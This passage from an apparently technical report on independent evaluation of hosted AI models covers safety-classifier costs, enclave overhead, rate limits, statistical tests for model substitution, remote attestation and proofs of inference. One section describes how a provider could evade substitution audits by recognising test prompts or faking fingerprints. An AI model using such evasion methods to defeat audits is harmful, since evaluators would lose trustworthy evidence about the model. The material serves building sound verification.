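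No published study appears to measure the full set of controls together on a hosted language model. The closest is a test in *MCP Guardian* (2025), which put authentication, rate limiting, request scanning and logging in front of a small weather-forecast server. On a virtual machine with eight processor cores, the median response time rose from 25.1 to 28.9 ms (about 15%). The scanner only looked for suspicious text patterns, which takes much less computation than running a safety classifier. Adding up results from separate studies is a poor substitute, because their hardware and loads differ and several of the gateway figures already include authentication.

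### Safety classifiers

Anthropic's published figures for its classifiers measure computing cost rather than latency. The 2025 system used two classifiers, one for questions and one for answers, both built from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and added 23.7% to the cost of running it. Anthropic estimated this from the cost per token on a random sample of its chatbot traffic. If the classifiers run on their own hardware alongside the model, the provider pays for the extra computation, but the user may wait barely any longer.

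The 2026 version is much cheaper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how Anthropic reduced the cost in stages. Suppose a thorough classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. In an intermediate design, a model about a third as expensive screened everything and passed on roughly 10%, for an average cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

In the final design, the first screening is done by a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads activations the protected model has already computed and so adds almost no computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues put such a probe at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges on for further screening. Average computation then falls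 to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the intermediate design's, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

In Anthropic's comparison of systems, the final version's overhead is 3.5% of the previous classifiers' overhead. The previous classifiers added 23.7% to the model's own usage, so the final version adds about 0.8%. Anthropic reports roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which is reasonably close given that the models and classifiers in the two calculations aren't identical. All of these figures come from Anthropic, and none of them measures latency.

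An evaluator may also face longer delays than average. If it sends only questions about cyberattacks, far more than 5.5% of them could go to the more compute-intensive classifier. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own two-stage screen, reports a median delay of 53 ms, but about 10% of requests needed a second analysis, and their typical delay was 571 ms. The average delay is therefore about 105 ms, close to the 100 ms in the example above. Over 1,000 sequential calls, that adds up to under two minutes, but it would be nine and a half minutes if every question triggered the second analysis.

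### Trusted hardware and proofs of inference

A trusted execution environment encrypts data in memory and between chips to prevent the machine's operator from reading it. How much this slows a model is disputed, partly because the people measuring it have different interests and workloads.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) report little overhead in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, but several of them worked for Phala Network, which has a stake in confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026) also report low overhead in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and their employer, Confidential.ai, probably has a similar interest. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), at the University of Murcia and IBM Research, report higher overhead in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, as do Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), at Mozilla's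 Anonym, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*.

| Study | Hardware | Model and load | Cost of the protected mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | NVIDIA Hopper GPUs | Various models, typical queries | Under 7% for most queries |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several models taking turns in memory | 31–41% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% less throughput; first token 21.8% later |
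| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% less throughput; first token 27.8% later |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | About 1.5% with four, 3% with eight |

The throughput losses given here for the two H100 studies are percentages of normal-mode throughput. Both papers instead report how much faster normal mode is, which gives larger numbers, such as 45–70%.

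Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests' workloads. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues repeatedly swapped models in and out of the GPU, and the machine had to encrypt and decrypt the weights each time. An evaluation of one model that stays loaded would avoid this overhead.

Asad and Grunseid trace another large delay to the instructions that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode because the channel is encrypted. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long as in normal mode. When the program recorded the instructions once and replayed them as a single unit, the slowdown fell to 4%. They saw performance losses of 30–40% with standard software that hadn't been adapted this way. They didn't measure start-up or attestation, the signed report of which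 software is running.

A slowdown of 1–3% would add 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to the 500-token example. Wang and colleagues found that whole requests took 21% longer with the smaller model and 27% longer with the larger one. Increases of that size would add 2.3 to 2.9 seconds to the example, more than 20 times as much as the gateway's checks.

Sending many requests at once can add to the delay. With 32 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in protected mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode, because the protected server had already reached its capacity. With 40 or 50 requests, when both modes were at or near capacity, the gap shrank to 9.7%. An evaluator that sends a whole test at once could exceed the server's capacity well before using up its quota.

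A provider can also put only the gateway in trusted hardware. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a relay of this type added a median of 5.7 ms to small requests, compared with 3.7 ms for the same software outside trusted hardware. Opening each session added another 12 ms. In 100 paired requests to a real provider, the first token arrived a median of 19.5 ms later, while the provider's own response times varied by hundreds of milliseconds. This setup protects requests as they pass through the relay but not inside the model's servers.

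Proofs of inference are cryptographic evidence that a particular model computed a particular answer. They take much more computing than signatures like those in *AEX*, because a signature covers only a short hash, whatever the size of the model, while a proof has to cover the whole computation. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 500-token answer from a model with 70 billion parameters involves about 70 trillion operations. Proving them generally takes far more computing than performing them. The provider could create the proof after sending the answer, as with asynchronous logging, but someone would still have to pay for the computing, and that cost can't be estimated from the one-millisecond receipts.

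### How quotas stretch an evaluation

Tests in which the model works through a long task use many more tokens than a list of questions, because each request has to include everything that has happened so far. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and each step adds 400 tokens, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. The requests then contain

$$400 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) \approx 2 \text{ million tokens}$$

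although the finished transcript has only 40,000.

An evaluation with 500 such tasks and ten attempts at each needs 5,000 attempts and 10 billion tokens. How long that takes depends on the quota:

| Quota, in tokens a minute | Minimum time for 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 million | About 17 hours |
| 2 million | About 3.5 days |
| 400,000 | About 17 days |

These times assume that the quota counts every token equally and that the evaluator uses all of it around the clock. Seventeen days is more than half of the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum, and a mistake in the set-up could force the evaluator to start again.

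The gateway's checks hardly matter by comparison. The evaluation makes 500,000 requests. With the earlier illustrative values and 200-token replies, each takes about 4.9 seconds, of which the controls account for 107 ms. If 100 attempts run in parallel, the whole evaluation needs a little under 7 hours, including about 9 minutes for the controls. The total time is roughly the larger of two numbers:

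$$T_{\text{total}} \approx \max\left(\frac{N\,T}{k},\; \frac{V}{q}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of requests, $T$ the time each takes, $k$ the number running at once, $V$ the total number of tokens and $q$ the quota per minute. Running more attempts in parallel reduces the 7 hours but not the 17 hours or 17 days.

Caching can greatly shorten the evaluation, since each request mostly repeats the previous one and Anthropic's quotas for most models don't count cached input. Only about 60,000 tokens per attempt are new. If the cache worked every time, the evaluation would use 300 million tokens of quota and take about 12.5 hours at 400,000 tokens a minute, instead of 17 days.

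A provider can also reserve capacity for one customer. Google's cloud service offered this as Provisioned Throughput when Ansari recorded its options in May 2026. An evaluator with reserved capacity wouldn't have to compete with other customers, but it would still need to reserve enough.

Low quotas can delay even a small test. *The NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), which tests how well models handle the rules Nordic hospitals use to classify patients, describes running 13 logic tasks on consumer subscriptions. The tests of Anthropic's models reached the usage limit partway through, so the run was spread over a couple of days. The tests of OpenAI's and Google's models finished without interruption. Consumer subscriptions have different limits from APIs, so this doesn't show how long the same test would take a professional evaluator.

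Some researchers have to use the consumer product because that is what they want to study. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) lists rate limits, bot detection, and terms of service that restrict automated use among the obstacles to testing health chatbots. An API is easier to work with but may lack the account memory or safety filters that consumers get.

### Complaints about low limits and timeouts

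In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed practical obstacles that evaluators face, including "crushingly low rate limits", servers that time out with very large, slow models, and software bugs that appear only after hours of testing. They gave no figures, and where they lacked published sources they relied partly on their own experience. Several of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from higher limits, but people in those jobs are also the most likely to know about these obstacles.

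Timeouts can waste much of a quota. If each request has a 1% chance of timing out, an attempt with 100 requests has only a 37% chance of finishing without a timeout. A script that restarts the attempt after every timeout needs about 173 requests on average per completed attempt, while one that saves its progress and repeats only the failed request needs about 101.

Brundage and colleagues point out that tests of the AI system itself may need to run without rate limits, but that special treatment would undermine a test of the provider's platform controls. For example, an evaluator checking whether the provider notices a criminal who spreads an attack over several accounts should have the same quotas as the criminal.

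Slow evaluations also give the model more time to change. According to Brundage and colleagues, providers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results, or switch to a weaker or compressed version when their servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. An evaluator with a quota of 400,000 tokens a minute would have to find a way to detect such changes over 17 days or assume that none occurred.

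## Statistical tests of which model a session used

An evaluator can't tell from an answer whether the model has changed since the day before. The provider's software writes both the model name in each response and the version in the request log, so neither is independent evidence of which model answered.

Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much either. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models questions such as "Who are you?" The answers usually gave the model's family and developer, but questions about its size or compression had success rates below 5%. When the researchers added a hidden instruction saying that the model was Meta's LLaMA, other companies' models generally identified themselves as LLaMA.

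Evaluators can instead look for statistical differences in how models answer. These tests work fairly well when a provider has replaced the whole model, but much less well when it has replaced only a few answers.

### Innocent and deliberate differences

Some differences are not deliberate. Brundage and colleagues describe unannounced updates and overload switches. A provider might also change a filter, edit the system prompt, or serve a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits and is cheaper to run. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) names further training and distillation as other changes that deployed models undergo.

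The clearest evidence of deliberate substitution concerns resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites an audit of such services in which 45.83% of endpoints (addresses where programs can reach a model) advertising well-known models failed a fingerprint check. *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines a fingerprint as a signature that distinguishes one model from others. It usually comes from the model's natural behavior, whereas developers add a watermark on purpose.

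Resellers substitute models to save money, so their conduct doesn't show how often, if ever, developers try to do well on safety tests by giving known evaluators a special version. Special treatment can also be part of the agreement, such as turning filters off for the evaluator.

### How a two-sample test works

Suppose an evaluator sends the prompt "Choose red, green or blue" 100 times from its own account and 100 times from another.

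| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's account | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Other account | 40 | 35 | 25 |

If both accounts reach the same model with the same settings, the best estimate of the expected counts is the average of the two rows: 50, 32.5 and 17.5. One common measure of distance is the chi-squared statistic, which compares each observed count $O$ with its expected count $E$:

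$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} \approx 10.8$$

Even two identical models would rarely give exactly the same counts, so the evaluator needs to know how large the distance could be by chance. It can randomly split all 200 answers into two groups of 100, recalculate the distance, and repeat this thousands of times. Only about 1 in 200 random splits would have a distance of 10.8 or more, so the evaluator would conclude that the accounts probably differ.

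With only 20 answers from each account, in the same proportions, the distance would be 2.2, and about a third of random splits would match or exceed it. A low quota can therefore hide a real difference.

A test's false-alarm rate is how often it reports that two sources differ when they are the same. The evaluator usually sets this rate in advance, often at 5%. The test's power is how often it detects a difference when there is one.

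### Model equality testing in 2024

Counting categories doesn't work for longer answers, because almost every answer is unique. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers position by position instead. Their similarity score $k$ counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The distance between two sources is then

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

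where $x$ and $x'$ are answers from one source, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the other, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. If the sources are the same, answers are as similar across them as within each one, and $D$ is zero apart from chance.

The researchers asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, with an average of ten samples per prompt and up to 50 tokens in each sample. With these 250 samples from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of the same model. It always detected a swap to a different model, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where power was around 75%.

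They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as a different model's answers would, though the test can't show whether the cause was compression, a software error or something else. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

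### Where simpler comparisons fail

Evaluators can't reliably replace statistical tests with a direct comparison of texts, even if they set the model to choose the most likely token every time. Differences in hardware and software can change a token even when the weights are the same. When Cai and colleagues tried this comparison with 100 prompts on two small open models, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies.

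Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantised copy were right around 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores were hardly more useful. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, one Llama model scored 78.17% and its quantised copy 77.84%.

Log probabilities were more sensitive to changes in the weights, but they also varied somewhat with hardware and software. The auditor needs its own copy of the model to compare them, and the provider can stop returning them.

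### A cheaper test that works on closed models

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) returns to simple choices like the one between colours, using five prompts that each ask a model to choose from a short list. Models strongly favour certain options even when told to choose at random, so the frequencies of a model's answers form a fingerprint. The test computes a chi-squared result for each prompt and combines the five, giving most weight to the clearest differences, so a clear difference on one prompt can be enough to tell two models apart.

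The reference fingerprint takes 5,000 requests, and each later audit takes 250. For the four models whose costs the researchers estimated, a fingerprint cost 6 to 96 cents and an audit less than 5 cents. They tested 16 models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, in all 240 combinations of claimed model and substitute.

For each of those four models, the test reached the right decision in more than 99.5% of audits. However, that figure averages over 15 substitutes and only one honest case, so the false-alarm rate could be nearly 8%.

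Changes in settings are a bigger problem. Adding an instruction such as "answer in lowercase" made the test flag an unchanged DeepSeek model in at least 99% of audits. To someone auditing a reseller, this looks like a false alarm. A safety evaluator would also want to know about a changed system prompt, but the test can't distinguish that from a changed model.

### Swapping only some of the answers

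Now suppose that a provider replaces the model for only 1% of requests, and that each check recognises a swapped answer half the time. Every check then has a 0.5% chance of catching a swap, and the chance of catching at least one in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-0.01 \times 0.5)^n$$

That gives 39% for 100 checks and 95% for 600.

This calculation assumes the check never flags a genuine answer. If it wrongly flags even 0.5% of them, an honest provider will produce about three alarms in 600 checks and the dishonest one about six. To keep the risk of accusing an honest provider below 5%, the evaluator has to require at least seven alarms before accusing anyone. The dishonest provider would reach seven only about 39% of the time, so the extra 500 checks would gain nothing. Restoring the 95% chance of detection would take more than 3,000 checks.

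Random swaps at this rate would barely affect most evaluations, since they can shift an average success rate by at most about one percentage point. Targeted swaps could matter much more, because the 1% swapped in a 500-question evaluation might be the only five questions that the real model could solve. Identity checks that use other prompts would miss those swaps.

Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from a quantised copy, the 2024 method flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider.

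Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test specifically for partial substitution. It runs every answer through the auditor's own copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising the text is:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (its negative log probability), $H_t$ is the expected surprise at that point under the model, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprise. The test first adjusts the temperature to fit the whole batch, because an honest provider's settings tend to shift all answers together. It then counts the answers with $z$ above 3. The auditor sets the alarm threshold by running the same procedure on its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

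In one set of tests, with short answers, the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B. The percentages show how often the test detected the substitution.

| Substitute | Share of answers swapped | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 5% | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| | 10% | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| | 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 5% | 52% | 76% | 96% |
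| | 10% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on all 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers considered honest. Two older methods, an adapted version of the 2024 test and the rank-based uniformity test, detected none of the 10% substitutions with 200 requests when they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings. For each prompt, the rank-based test compares one answer from the API with about 100 from a local copy (*DiFR*, 2025). Mei and colleagues ran this comparison of methods themselves, so an independent replication would be useful.

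With longer answers, their test detected the previous Qwen release from the developer's own platform at most 7% of the time, even with a quarter of the answers swapped and 400 requests. It also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

### What a determined provider can do

A provider that recognises a test prompt can send it to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. Fixed prompts are easy to recognise, especially when the same account sends each one 50 times. Miao and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Providers can also rewrite answers before returning them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) says this can obscure the already subtle differences between models in the same family. Mei and colleagues cite research showing that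 providers can fake fingerprints.

An evaluator can make its test prompts harder for the provider to recognise by keeping them secret and mixing them with its ordinary questions. The 2024 test works with any prompts, including the evaluation's own. These measures don't help if the provider treats the evaluator's whole account differently, because it then doesn't need to recognise individual prompts.

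### The limits for a single session

The tests on Llama and Qwen could use published weights, which the auditor can run on its own machine. An evaluator of a closed model doesn't have the weights. Miao and colleagues tested closed models, but treated the developer's official API as the trusted reference. An evaluator who wants to check the developer has no independent reference, even when a cloud company also hosts the model, because that company depends on the developer for the weights.

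The evaluator can therefore compare its session only with another endpoint, or with the same endpoint at another time. If the outputs match, both sets may come from the same wrong model. If they differ, the test doesn't show which set came from the agreed model.

Comparisons over time are more useful. An evaluator that takes a fingerprint on the first day and repeats the check daily has a good chance of noticing if the provider switches completely to another model partway through, but it can't detect that the provider served the wrong model from the start. It could also repeat the test after the model's release to see whether the public version behaves like the one it evaluated, provided the settings are the same. Later checks are easier if the developer keeps the evaluated version available. Charnock and colleagues recommend such stable access so that others can repeat the evaluation.

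The checks also use up quota. Over 17 days, the first fingerprint and a daily audit would take 9,250 requests, nearly twice as many as an evaluation with 500 questions and ten attempts at each. The answers are very short, so they use few tokens, but at 50 requests a minute they would still take about three hours in total. Testing every day also increases the risk of a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, an honest provider would have a 58% chance of failing at least one of 17 independent tests. To keep the overall risk near 5%, the evaluator would need a threshold of around 0.3% for each test.

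Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it as low as possible, whereas safety evaluators often want the model to reason at length. A match on quick choices doesn't prove that the same model handled the long tasks. A match on any task also doesn't show what the provider logged, whether it deleted the questions, or whether it used them for training.

Brundage and colleagues reserve statistical signatures for the second of their four assurance levels, where auditors use them to confirm that the deployed model is the one they audited. At the first level, auditors largely rely on the company's assurance that the two are the same.

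### Blind accounts

A blind account is one that the provider can't link to the evaluator. The evaluator sends the same prompts from its known account and the blind one, with the same settings and at the same times of day, and runs a two-sample test on the answers. If the provider gives the evaluator's known account a different model, this comparison is much more likely to reveal it than any test within that account.

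This comparison works best for a model already on sale. Before release, ordinary customers have no access, so the evaluator has nothing to compare against. A version supplied without refusal training will also differ from the public one by agreement, so the evaluator's known account would need to include the ordinary commercial version, with the usual filters and system prompt, just for this comparison.

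Payment details, a shared network address, or the same unusual prompts arriving from two accounts could reveal that the blind account belongs to the evaluator. The evaluator also can't use its most dangerous questions, because filters might block them and the provider might ban the account. Harmless choices between colours or numbers avoid that problem, although systems that detect distillation may still flag 250 repetitive requests.

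The contract may be a bigger obstacle. Provider terms can restrict automated testing, and an evaluation agreement might limit the evaluator to named accounts. Opening an account under a false name could breach either and lead to the evaluator losing access. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours that would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. The wording of a safe harbour would determine whether it covered accounts with concealed owners.

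An evaluator could instead negotiate permission in advance. The agreement might allow a few unannounced accounts, limit them to harmless prompts and a fixed number of requests, and have a regulator or another third party hold the list of accounts until the evaluation ends. The developer would know that the accounts existed, but not which ones they were. Existing customers could also volunteer to run the prompts from their own accounts, if their terms allow it, so nobody would need a false name.

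## What attestation and cryptographic proofs can establish about a session

Statistical tests compare one set of answers with another, so they help little when every set comes from the developer. Remote attestation can use a chip's signature to tie a single session to a particular set of weights, and proofs of inference can do the same using mathematics. Neither can confirm everything a provider promises about the session.

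### Remote attestation, step by step

In a trusted execution environment, or enclave, the processor encrypts everything in memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an outsider can check what is running inside. Each chip leaves the factory with secret numbers, from which it derives a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can tell whether a signature came from a genuine chip. An evaluator that wants to send its 500 network-intrusion questions to a model in an enclave can then proceed like this:

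1. The enclave starts. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the model. The hashes typically form a chain, like those of log entries, and the final value is called the measurement.
2. The enclave creates a fresh key pair.
3. The evaluator sends a nonce, a long random number that it has just chosen.
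4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the enclave's public key and the nonce.
5. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurement with the value the two sides agreed on beforehand.
6. If everything matches, the evaluator uses the public key in the report to open an encrypted channel, and sends its questions.

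Without the nonce, the provider could replay an old report from an enclave it has since replaced. If the report did not contain the public key, the provider could forward a report from a genuine enclave while getting the evaluator to open the channel to a different machine.

The weights usually arrive after the enclave has started, so the first measurement doesn't include them. The attested software has to hash the weights as it loads them and put the hash in another signed report. An evaluator can compare hashes to tell whether two sessions used the same weights, but if it has never seen the weights, it can't tell whether they belong to the model named in the agreement. The hash is therefore much more useful if the provider publishes it and serves the public from the same weights.

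### Knowing what the measured software does

A valid attestation report can describe unsafe software. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave with a remote-login service that an administrator could use to change the code after the chip has signed the report. A program that no outsider has inspected could also send the evaluator's questions out over the network.

The evaluator needs to know which source code the measurement corresponds to. With reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the published source gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and so the same measurement. The evaluator can compile the source itself or rely on others to do so, and a single honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.

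Developers don't want to publish all the code that runs their models, because it contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting them black out the sensitive parts. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. These functions, such as one that adds two arrays, cannot send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can hide parts of its scoring code in the same way. This compromise seems sensible, but it requires a developer to build its program entirely from approved functions, which turned out to be difficult.

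### Three prototype audits

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tested an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). The enclave ran on a Microsoft cloud machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. Instead of secret assets, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows from a public biology dataset. Each side also provided a fake version of its asset so a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real one. Both sides approved the code before the enclave ran it, and the enclave shut down after sending the results.

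The procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it, but OpenMined later pointed out in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that it didn't protect anything secret. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

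Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, added a way to publish the result. The auditor and the model provider each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. A reader can verify that the model got that score on the test without seeing the weights or the questions.

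Schnabl and colleagues built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which ran the model on ordinary processors rather than a GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight so that it would fit in memory. On 500 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave, and 52.6% and 48.6% on two machines without enclaves. The standard error is about two percentage points, so these differences could easily be chance. An uncompressed copy on a GPU scored 58.9%, and they attribute that gap to the compression and a smaller context size. The enclave therefore doesn't seem to have affected the answers, but its memory limits forced them to test a weaker version of the model.

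On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary commercial model in the post *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts.

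The enclave ran on Google Cloud, with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the outputs and had its own staff evaluate them. According to OpenMined, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses.

In their 2026 report on the pilot, Trask and colleagues describe three weaknesses in this protection. Some of the code could neither be inspected nor checked against the approved list, because replacing all of Google's proprietary functions with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The individual builds of the operating system weren't reproducible, because they need private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

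The pilot therefore protects well against an accidental leak, such as prompts ending up in a training set because they were in an ordinary log. It is weaker evidence against deliberate cheating by Google, which supplied the model, the uninspected code, the cloud and the verification service. Trask and colleagues reported no scores, so the pilot is little help in judging how safe the model is.

The Gemini pilot ran its model on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, so it only partly resolves the doubts about efficiency at scale, which Brundage and colleagues had also raised in January. The largest models need many machines, which would all have to attest to each other and encrypt the traffic between them. The organisers of the 2024 pilot warned that even the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information.

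### Commercial services in 2026

An evaluator can already rent an enclave from Google or Amazon and run an open model in it, but needs the developer's cooperation to do this with a closed model. Ansari found no attested inference in the model APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Vertex AI or AWS Bedrock, and thought integrating it could take two to three years. Ansari considers the obstacle to be the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology.

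Anthropic and Google sign the reasoning that some of their models return so that they can confirm a customer hasn't altered it before sending it back in the next request. According to Ansari, these signatures don't give third parties a way to verify where an answer came from.

More pilots may follow. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the assets of both AI developers and data owners, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

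### Commitments and proofs of inference

A proof of inference needs no special hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment $C$ to the weights $W$. The simplest commitment is a hash of the weights and a secret random number, made like the hashes that hide text in a request log. With each answer, the provider proves that it knows weights that match $C$ and that running them on the prompt gives that answer. A zero-knowledge proof lets the evaluator verify this without learning anything else about the weights.

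It may seem that the evaluator would have to repeat the whole computation to check it. A small example shows why it doesn't. Models spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Suppose that the weights are $W$, the numbers coming into a layer are $X$, and the provider claims that their product is $Y$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 13 \\ 6 & 16 \end{pmatrix}$$

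The last entry should be 15. To test $Y$, the checker picks a random vector, say $v = (1, 2)$, after the provider has fixed its answer. It computes $Yv = (30, 38)$, then $Xv = (9, 12)$ and $W(Xv) = (30, 36)$. Since $Yv$ and $W(Xv)$ differ, $Y$ can't be right.

The checker only multiplies matrices by vectors. For matrices 4,096 numbers wide, this takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product. A wrong $Y$ could pass if the random vector $v$ cancels out the error, but this is extremely unlikely when the entries of $v$ come from a large range.

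In this example the checker sees the weights. Real proof systems run similar checks on committed numbers, which they hide with random masks. They also need extra techniques for the steps that aren't multiplications. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of the model and links the proofs with hashes of the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The verifier also compares the weight commitment with the model's announced identity.

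Researchers have applied cryptographic proofs to fairly large models, with some compromises. *Sable* (2026) proves every rounding step for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, but doesn't yet hide the weights. zkLLM hides the weights, but in tests for *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), generating a proof for a seven-billion-parameter model took about 250 to 340 times as long as running the model. Ansari thought in September that zero-knowledge proofs would need another five to ten years of research before providers could use them with frontier models.

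*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also points out that most of these systems prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas commercial servers use rounded decimals and many shortcuts. The two versions can choose different tokens when two options are almost tied. An honest provider would then be unable to prove the answer it gave.

### Recomputing part of the work

Spot checks cost less because they examine only a sample of the computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, give a simple version. The provider runs the model, puts all the activations into a Merkle tree and sends the root with the answer. The verifier picks one output neuron at random and asks for its activation $a_j$, the activations $a_i$ that feed into it, and the weights $w_{ij}$ between them. It then checks that

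$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Next it picks one of the neurons that fed into the first and does the same again, until it reaches the prompt. The provider has to commit to the activations before it learns the path, or it could invent numbers to fit.

The first method considered was checking single neurons at random, but the discrepancies between two models appeared mainly in the later layers. A random check in an early layer would probably pass even if the final answer was wrong. Following a path through the network ensures the check covers every layer.

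In tests with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and the language model Llama-2-7B, the check caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the agreed model. Attempts to forge matching activations also failed. Creating the evidence took milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. Anchuri and colleagues mention detecting "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model but gives users a biased one, as a possible application.

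For a safety evaluation, however, the method has two serious limitations. It can only detect substantially different models, while a provider might prefer to substitute a version with slightly more refusal training. Each check also reveals some weights and activations, which the developer of a closed model would probably not accept.

Activation fingerprints have a similar limitation. The provider sends a short record of some of the model's internal numbers, and a verifier with the same weights recomputes and compares them. Song points out that systems such as TOPLOC, SVIP and DiFR work when the verifier has the weights, the full text the model received and the random seed, which customers of a closed model don't have. These systems might suit a government body if a developer agreed to give it a copy of the weights.

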